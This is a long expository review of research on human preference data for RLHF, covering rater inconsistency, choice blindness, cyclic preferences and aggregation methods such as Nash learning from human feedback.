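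The results also give little support to the common view that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring. Chance-corrected agreement between students was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences derived from scores. Christiano and colleagues had the impression that comparisons were more consistent, but they weren't working with judgements of text. The cases students disagreed about most also changed with the method, with an overlap of only about a quarter. A developer therefore can't assume that pairs that divide raters under one method are inherently difficult.

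The choice between scores and comparisons can matter more when developers use the labels to decide which model is better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 replies to a new prompt, and people judged that reply against one from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the two replies, the win rate was 33.9% for unselected replies, 39.2% for those picked by the score-trained model, and 45.1% for those picked by the comparison-trained model. When people scored the replies instead, the two reward models raised the win rate by almost the same amount, 5 and 4.3 points, so training on comparisons had an advantage only when the evaluation also used comparisons.

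### When a third option appears

A choice between two options can also depend on what else is available. In an experiment that Simonson and Tversky published in 1992, people chose between two Minolta cameras, one for about $170 and one for about $240, and split evenly. Another group could also choose a third camera for about $470, which made the $240 camera a compromise between the cheapest and the most expensive. In this group, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% the cheapest. Among people who picked one of the original two, the share who picked the $240 camera rose from 50% to 72%.

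This would be impossible if each camera had a fixed score and people followed the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets, in which an option's share is proportional to the exponential of its score. A new option would then take customers from the others in proportion to their shares, so two equally popular cameras would stay equally popular.

If a similar effect occurs with text, rankings like those of the InstructGPT raters could introduce it into training data. The label for any two replies would then depend partly on the other replies ranked with them, which are missing from the record of that pair. The effect may be weaker for text, since replies rarely differ on two features as plain as price and quality.

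### Fitting the rater to the model

If the question affects the answer, developers could try to choose a question that suits their learning algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). People first learned that a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

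There are at least two reasonable ways to judge a path. One is to add up the points it collects, which is what most RLHF algorithms assume people do. The other is to ask how far it falls short of the best possible driving. The researchers call this shortfall regret, and here it applies to a single path. Both measures can go into the formula from the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points_A − points_B)))

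P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(shortfall_B − shortfall_A)))

Suppose path A makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, while path B makes three moves straight towards the destination. A scores −2 points and B scores −3, so the first formula gives A a 73% chance of being the rater's choice. But A leaves the vehicle six moves further from its destination than B does. Even with the coin, A falls 5 points short of the best possible driving, while B matches it, so the second formula gives B a 99% chance. An algorithm that assumes the wrong formula will misinterpret the rater's choice, even if the rater made no mistake.

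The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one formula or the other. In the first study, the screen showed either the points or the shortfall for each path. This required the true reward, which developers don't know, so the study tested only whether the approach could work in principle. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two measures and practised using it. The third changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

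| What changed | Target | Did choices fit the target formula better? | Did the algorithm learn a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on screen | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Information on screen | Shortfall | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Shortfall | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Points | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question | Shortfall | No clear change | Yes |

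The researchers judged the learned rewards by how often these led to nearly optimal driving. The first study had about 40 people in each group, the second had 10 and the third had 9. The statistical tests compared individual labels, and each person supplied dozens, so a few unusual raters could have affected the results of the smaller studies.

Two follow-ups suggest that such influence is hard to control. People who had learned to count points in the driving game kept doing so in a spaceship game, but people who had learned to work out the shortfall did not, perhaps because they were tired. In a version of the driving game with an element of chance, a question meant to make people consider expected outcomes had a clearer effect on how closely they followed the shortfall formula.

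One might object that this tells raters what to say, because people who have learned to count points will give answers that fit a formula about points, whatever they would have said otherwise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how a person turns their views about what is good into a choice, and leave the views themselves, the person's underlying reward, unchanged.

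This reply works well in the driving game. Everyone had learned the same point values, so the researchers could compare what the algorithm learned with those values, and in most cases it learned more from the people the researchers had influenced. But raters who judge text have no such values to apply, and some may not have a view about which response is better until the question makes them form one. If so, there may be no underlying reward for the intervention to leave unchanged, and a new question may measure something else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite research that treats raters' judgements as survey answers rather than observations of a stable preference, a view that makes their reply harder to apply outside the game.

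The ordinary question also influences people's answers, so the objection doesn't favour keeping it. In the spaceship game, the answers of people with no special training fitted the shortfall formula more closely than the answers of people trained to count points fitted the points formula. An algorithm based on the points formula would therefore misinterpret many of the untrained people's answers. Developers have to choose a question and a formula, and it seems better to choose ones that match.

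People trained to count points made choices that fitted the intended formula better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward from those choices, so a better fit doesn't show that the data have improved. The researchers attribute the worse reward to the formula itself, because points collected on short paths may not contain enough information to identify the reward. They suggest collecting judgements of both points and decisions in future. For example, people who count points can report that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people who judge decisions can report that buying the ticket was a mistake.

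## Whether a recorded choice expresses a preference at all

People reverse their answers over time and when the form of a question changes. Both findings are consistent with people having preferences and reporting them imperfectly, but also with some people having no preference until somebody asks. The label looks the same either way, because a rater has to choose an option to continue.

### Where an answer can come from

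The idea that people answer without having an opinion comes from research on elections. Interviewers questioned the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and people's answers on policy issues in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) concluded that many people had no real view and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The answers may also have varied because the questions were vague, which makes even people with firm views answer inconsistently, or because some people changed their minds between interviews.

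A constructed preference is one that a person puts together while answering. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) bases this idea partly on the finding that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. These reversals go mostly in one direction, which wouldn't happen if people answered at random. A constructed preference therefore carries some information about what a person cares about, but it can change when the task draws attention to something else.

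*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to AI training data and adds two more. A measurement artefact is an answer that reflects a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading a reply or misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference is a real attitude, which should stay stable over time and across wordings, fit the person's other views and predict what they do. The table shows what each of these would look like in clear cases.

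| Source of the answer | Same question later | Same question in other words | Replies in the other order | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Random | Random | Random | No pattern |
| Constructed preference | Same, if the same features stand out | Often changes | May change | Loose pattern |
| Artefact: always picking the left reply | Same | Same | Changes | No pattern |
| Genuine preference | Same | Same | Same | Clear pattern |
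| Unintended reading of "helpful" | Same | Same | Same | Clear pattern |

The last two rows of the table are identical. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have lost their job. One reply lists the deadlines for claiming benefits, and another offers sympathy. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pick the list of deadlines today, next week and when the replies swap sides. The preference is genuine, but if the developer meant emotional support, the rater's choice measures the wrong thing.

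Finding such cases takes other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the instructions or checking whether groups that otherwise judge alike split on particular questions. A developer should clarify an instruction that raters read differently, but may need different models for raters who want different things.

### One rater, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing data sets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

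Ghafouri and colleagues searched each data set for pairs of similar items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The researchers required a similarity of 0.9 for PRISM, where 1 means identical, but only 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical replies. In nearly all the others, the person had scored two different replies to the same prompt, which is what PRISM asked people to do. An appendix gives a much higher PRISM rate, 54.9%, from 43,933 pairs at the same threshold. Those pairs were probably matched on prompts alone, and so include many more cases of different replies.

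The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected one prompt to score higher. A rater who scored that prompt higher by 15 points or more, as expected, still counted as inconsistent.

The threshold matters too. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the differences between paired scores. If these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation however careful the raters are.

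The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical and the scores still differed by 15 to 90 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. The researchers sorted the cases by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Average difference in points |
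|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

All 44 cases had failed the same consistency test, so the researchers sorted them by judging whether the reply was clearly good or bad and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They regard this close match between content and category as support for their scheme, but they had used the content to choose the category. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also note that they examined only inconsistent answers, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

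Some of these cases may come from scores given at the same time rather than from changes over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people scored two replies from the same model together. If the model produced the same short reply twice, they had to score two identical texts, and a person might push one slider to the top and barely touch the other.

All of this evidence also concerns ratings, and a person's rating can change without changing which answer they prefer. The person who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 would have preferred it both times if they had given a rival answer 40 on both occasions. Kirk and colleagues warn that a slider adds some noise to each person's scores because it is a harder task. The 44 cases show that individual ratings can be very unreliable, but not how often the same people would have reversed a choice between two replies.

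### Two wordings of one request

The researchers judged that three of the seven PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a prompt about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a prompt about manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

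| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as constructed preferences, because raters seemed to respond to surface wording. The averages support this only for the reactor prompts. For the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the average barely changed, so the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. Ordinary wavering would produce the same pattern. Since nobody rated the same wording twice, the data can't show how much of the change came from the wording.

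The reactor prompts may also differ in substance. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two from each set. Two very similar prompts in the final data may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in how harmful they are.

In the other four pairs, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. That looks like a mistake. The rater may have read the scale backwards, a possibility the researchers say they can't rule out. Other cases are more debatable. A single researcher decided which prompt in each pair should be milder. For example, that researcher expected a question about household items people use for self-injury to be less harmful when the writer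 claims to want to avoid the risks.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

The most striking claim in the study is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, from harmful to harmless or the reverse. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency differently. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme:

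inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

The half of the raters who were more consistent by this measure gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

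Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%. The published 18.6% probably also counts the 11 verdicts that changed when the researchers removed the consistent raters, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change if they removed half the raters at random. Verdicts in PluriHarms are also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale.

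A ceiling effect could explain why "consistent" raters gave higher scores. Suppose two people rate five harmless prompts and five self-harm prompts of increasing severity. Both give the harmless prompts 0. For the self-harm prompts, a strict rater gives 80, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and a lenient one gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Their orderings are compatible, and neither rater contradicts themselves. But the strict rater reaches the maximum score by the third self-harm prompt, so their scores bunch together. Their inconsistency ratio is about 0.03, while the lenient rater's is about 0.7. Removing the "inconsistent" rater would therefore remove the more lenient opinion.

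Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the link between inconsistency and leniency as evidence of a directional error, and they use it to answer some of their critics. Some critics say that better statistical models of noise could absorb the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that the four kinds of answer need different treatment. They would have developers discard a non-attitude, for example, but fix a question that produces artefacts. They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors favour one side. Other critics say that errors average out in large data sets, and Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic errors may not. Both replies are reasonable in principle, but the ceiling effect weakens the leniency example.

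Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. The researchers respond that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, though they give no figures for this. They also point out that inconsistency varies with content and wording, but inattention could vary in the same way, since raters have little reason to concentrate on a greeting.

They suggest repeating 5% of the questions, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 project where five people rate 2,000 items each. Each person would see 100 repeats, enough to estimate a repeat agreement of 70% to within about 9 percentage points. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats per person would be enough, but with 20 the margin would be about 20 points.

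The researchers accept that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data companies use, or how much they affect the resulting models. They also say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Explaining a choice that nobody made

A different kind of experiment tests whether people recognise their own choices. In 2005, psychologists showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers named this choice blindness. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

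Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with AI replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies from Bai and colleagues' data. After some choices, Wu showed them a single reply on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, this was the reply they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none.

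The justifications show that this figure covers several different reactions:

| What the justification did | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the reply the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected reply on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Was too vague to match either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

Only a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the rejected reply. In one, a person who had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. More than a third still described the person's original choice. These people may have kept their preference and barely read the new page. A justification counted as a detection only if it explicitly mentioned the swap, but nine people who never mentioned one in their justifications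 described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

The system recorded each person's real choice before the swap, which changed only what the person saw next, so the original labels remained correct. Wu argues, however, that people who notice a swap and say nothing produce the same corrupted training signal as those who miss it. The experiment shows that raters are poor at catching errors in the record of their choices, and that a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a label is right. It didn't test whether raters would choose differently if they saw the same pair again, which Wu lists as future work.

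Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) ran that test with faces in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. They had 40 people choose between faces, swapped some of the photographs, and later showed the same pairs again. People repeated 93.3% of their choices when there had been no swap, far above the 68% repeat agreement for AI answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. They repeated only 56.6% when the photographs had been swapped, and 43.8% when they hadn't noticed the swap. In a second experiment, openly handing people the rejected face had a smaller effect, so the extra time spent looking at it doesn't fully explain the result. People seem to have come to prefer the face they believed they had chosen.

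These results make it hard to argue that people who miss a swap never had a preference. If they had been choosing at random, they would have repeated about half of their unswapped choices. But an otherwise stable preference can still change because of a false belief about an earlier answer.

### From unstable answers to no preference

The argument that unstable answers don't express preferences, and don't belong in training data, has five steps:

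1. A rater gives different answers to the same question.
2. A rater with a preference would give the same answer every time.
3. So this rater has no preference on this question.
4. An answer with no preference behind it says nothing about what the rater values.
5. So developers should leave it out of the training data.

There is good evidence for the first step, at least when the options are close, but the second is much more doubtful. In their formal account, Ghafouri and colleagues assume that someone with a preference will almost always give matching answers under equivalent conditions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two options, yet two of their answers will match only 62.5% of the time. Researchers can still measure this weak preference. Over 20 independent answers, such a person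 would pick A about 15 times, whereas someone tossing a coin would pick A at least 15 times only 2% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences and agree that training on a 75% tendency can be defensible. They make exceptions for non-attitudes, where there is no tendency to find, and for tendencies that come from something irrelevant, such as the wording. Suppose a rater always picks A under one wording and picks it half the time under another. If the developer uses both wordings equally often, the rater picks A 75% of the time, but if the developer used only the first, the figure would be 100%. The figure therefore depends on the developer's mix of wordings as well as on the rater.

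PluriHarms itself contains evidence against the third step, at least for its raters in general. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it received everyone's average ratings instead. Knowing a person's earlier answers couldn't have helped if each new answer were random. Part of the improvement may come from learning how strictly the person uses the scale, but that is also a stable fact about them.

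Even if the fourth step is right, the fifth is difficult to carry out. Suppose a developer asks every question twice and keeps only the pairs with matching answers. Someone who guesses will match half the time, so half of the non-attitudes survive and look like firm preferences. If the two answers are independent, someone who picks A 75% of the time will choose A twice with probability 0.5625 and B twice with probability 0.0625. A therefore wins 90% of the remaining comparisons, and the score difference between A and B, measured in log-odds, doubles from ln 3 to ln 9. The same doubling occurs for any starting probability, because the filter squares the odds. Filtering therefore keeps the order of the two options but exaggerates how strongly people prefer one to the other.

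A rater who gives the same answer twice may not have had a preference before the first question. Johansson and colleagues point out that someone who picks an option by chance may come to favour it because they believe they chose it. Some of the 93.3% agreement in their experiment could have arisen this way. To find out what a rater preferred beforehand, researchers would need earlier evidence, such as the rater's views on related questions or their past behaviour.

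## Choices that form cycles, and what "best" then means

A rater can have a clear and stable preference between every two replies without any reply being the best. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will always prefer another reply to the one they have. Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have such cyclic preferences, but a group can have them even if none of its members do. When no reply is best, a developer has to decide what a learner should look for instead.

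### Transitive choices and transitive probabilities

Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. One cycle in someone's choices is only weak evidence that their preferences are not transitive, because mistakes can produce it. If a person has a firm order for three options but picks the wrong one with probability e in each comparison, their three choices form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of 10% produces a cycle 9% of the time, and deciding each comparison by coin toss produces one 25% of the time.

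Since people vary their answers, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, defined the idea for choice probabilities instead. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x over z) ≥ 1/2

When P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least 50%, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x over z) to be at least as large as the larger of them. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition, because the x–y and y–z score differences add up to the x–z difference. If x beats y 73% of the time and y beats z 73% of the time, the model predicts that x beats z 88% of the time.

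People's choices can violate the strong requirement without forming a cycle. Suppose almost everyone prefers a reply to a misspelt copy of it, and the copy ties with a third reply. Under the strong requirement, the correct version should also beat the third reply almost every time, but it will probably win only slightly more than half the time.

### Gambles built to produce a cycle

Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles. The first, a, paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before and had a 1/24 higher chance of winning, up to e, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Students saw the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to notice the large difference between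 a and e and choose the better chance.

Eight students made each of the ten comparisons 20 times over five weeks. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight broke weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five. One student described following exactly this rule and, when asked whether it could lead to cycles, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

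A rater could easily judge text in a similar way, picking the better-written reply unless the other is clearly more accurate. Suppose there are three replies, A, B and C, each slightly more accurate but slightly worse written than the one before. This rater may choose A over B and B over C, but C over A.

The experiment doesn't show how common this is. Tversky picked the eight students from 18 because their answers in a first session already followed the pattern. In a separate test with 36 unselected students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the differences in probability were larger.

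### One person with several orders

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test. They describe an adviser who chooses between pairs of places, A, B and C, to meet a student. She picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her preferences are transitive on each day, but across the three days she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so her combined choices look like a cycle.

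Switching between orders can't produce just any set of probabilities, however. A transitive order can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so for any mixture of orders

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is one form of the triangle inequality. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2. A second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, and therefore C over A 30%. Those choices meet weak stochastic transitivity, but the probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. This is above the limit of 2, so no mixture of transitive orders could produce them.

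Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight students exceeded the limits, but only one by more than chance could explain. The team then ran its own version of the experiment with 18 unselected students, three sets of five gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Of the 54 sets of results, two exceeded the limits significantly, both from the same student, and chance alone could produce that many.

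Switching between orders can explain most apparent cycles in these results, but this doesn't prove that people switch. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture including cyclic preferences might fit the same data. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) point out that some random ways of choosing rarely produce cycles, so a shortage of cycles doesn't prove that someone has a stable order.

### Fast cycles

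*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish cycles in people's preferences from cycles caused by noise. People answer more slowly and less consistently when they like two options about equally, so a cycle caused by noise should include some slow choices. The paper's test counts x as preferred to y if, for every time limit, the person has chosen x within that limit at least as often as y.

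The researchers applied the test to two earlier experiments with gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. For many sequences of options, the test couldn't settle every pair. Among the sequences where it settled every pair, an average of 19% of each person's were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. The researchers conclude that no model that combines transitive preferences with noise can explain these cycles.

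The test depends on speed reflecting strength of preference in the same way for every pair. If the adviser took the same time over every decision, each of her two-thirds majorities would pass the test, and the researchers would class her preferences as cyclic even though she follows a transitive order each day.

Some cycles also come from sensible rules. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which picking the one more likely to pay more can lead to a cycle. For example, suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A has a five in nine chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and so does C of paying more than A. Cycles were the most common pattern of preferences for some of their lotteries. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the psychologist Michael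 Birnbaum replied that shifting preferences combined with errors could explain those results.

Some people probably have cyclic preferences over some options, particularly when a small advantage on one feature is easy to overlook. But these experiments used gambles that researchers often designed to provoke cycles, so they don't measure how common cycles are when people judge text.

### A majority can form a cycle when nobody else does

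Disagreement between people is a more certain source of cycles. Suppose a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. This cycle is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The arithmetic is the same as in the adviser example, with groups of people in place of days of the week.

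*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often majority preferences form a cycle. With three replies, a cycle occurs in about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings. With more replies, the probability that some of them form a cycle quickly approaches 1, provided that at least three raters rank the replies independently and no reply is overwhelmingly better than the others.

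The result for many replies is weaker evidence about people's values than it might seem. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater draws a ranking at random, with better replies more likely to rank near the top. In their model, the chance that a new rater puts one reply above another follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. With enough raters, the majorities on a fixed set of replies of different quality would therefore contain no cycles. Cycles become almost certain because the number of raters stays fixed while the number of replies grows, so some majorities depend on which raters happened to take part. The result is a good reason to distrust majorities from small panels.

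### Three meanings of "best"

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. There can be at most one, and in a cycle of three there is none. Many algorithms for finding the best option assume that a Condorcet winner exists.

The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate against the others. One always exists, though several options may tie.

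A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses this name for a strategy that no other strategy beats, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one such mixture exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture puts all its weight on that option.

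Consider a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every option has an average win rate of 50%, so all three tie as Borda winners. To find the von Neumann winner, let a, b and c be the shares of the three options in a mixture. The chance that each option beats the mixture is

A: 0.5 + 0.2(b − c)

B: 0.5 + 0.2(c − a)

C: 0.5 + 0.2(a − b)

None of these can exceed 0.5, so b's share can't be larger than c's, c's can't be larger than a's, and a's can't be larger than b's. All three shares must therefore be one third.

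No scores can represent this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. A Bradley–Terry fit can only treat the three as equal, as if raters had no preferences. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, if no pair is exactly tied, scores can agree with every majority only when there is no cycle, whatever formula connects scores with choices.

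These particular probabilities add up to 2.1, so a group in which everyone has transitive preferences couldn't produce them. At least 10% of the group would need to have cyclic preferences.

### When the majority's favourite comes second

Even without a cycle, the definitions can give different winners. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 51%. But B's average is (49% + 90%)/2 = 69.5%, which makes B the Borda winner.

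A Bradley–Terry model ranks B first if the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. A small increase in an option's score changes the total loss in proportion to its predicted wins minus its actual wins, so the two must be equal for every option at the best fit. Each option's average predicted win rate therefore matches its actual one. Options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the options by average win rate, which is the Borda order. In this example, B's score is about 0.53 above A's, and A's is about 0.62 above C's.

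| Pair | Real choice probability | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 37% |
| A over C | 51% | 65% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

The averages are right, but all three predictions are wrong, and the first favours the wrong option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them in the order blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but RLHF would favour red because red wins seven pairwise votes in total and blue wins six.

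The result also depends on which comparisons developers collect. A would come first if C were left out of the data, or if 95% of the comparisons were between A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the Borda winner. This matters in practice because a language model can write many near-copies of one reply.

A reward model with a restricted form can make a worse mistake by ranking one option above another that every voter prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a case, in which the fitted reward has to be a linear function of a few fixed features. Large reward models learn their own features, so they are less restricted.

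### Training against an opponent

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for the von Neumann winner directly. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two replies and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle. In the ideal case, its predictions also don't depend on how often developers sampled each pair.

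The language model then plays a game against an opponent that answers the same prompts. The goal is the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

When preferences form a cycle, a policy trained only against its latest version could keep cycling through the same replies. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best answer to A is C, the best answer to C is B, and the best answer to B is A. The algorithm Nash-MD instead trains against a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. It also penalises moving away from the starting policy, which ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a policy that stores a separate probability for each reply, the distance to this equilibrium after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. *Structure from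 Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same game and penalty. Because of the penalty, the result only approximates the von Neumann winner.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three groups that each care about only one pair of replies. One group prefers B to A, another prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B.

| Share of the group that prefers B to A | Share of each other group | Reward model's choice | Nash mixture of A, B and C |
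|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | A every time | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| 36% | 32% | B every time | 32%, 32%, 36% |

A small change in the population switches the reward model's choice completely but barely changes the mixture. This advantage disappears when there is a Condorcet winner. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one of two replies, both methods always give that reply, and both switch to the other if a few people change sides. They propose a method that gives each group's favourite reply a share more in line with the group's size.

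Liu and colleagues prove that, without exact ties, the Nash solution is a single reply if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. This holds even if weaker replies form a cycle. In one of their examples, three replies form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them by 51% to 53%, so the solution is always the fourth. When there is no Condorcet winner, the solution mixes at least three replies. In their random-ranking model with a fixed panel of three raters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly with the square root of the number of replies, so a Condorcet winner is about ten times less likely with a hundred times as many replies.

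The experimental evidence for Nash learning is limited. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF model 60% of the time and beat the other twelve models in the test. But a version that trained only against the starting policy lost to the RLHF model 85% of the time. The researchers warn that the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, because the two relied on different models of human preferences, whose quality could affect the result.

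### Why a reward model may still be good enough

Cycles matter to a developer only if they involve the best replies, and the evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences is weak. Liu and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, full optimisation leads to the same reply with either method. Ranking also takes less computation with a reward model, which needs 64 scores to order 64 replies, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016 predictions.

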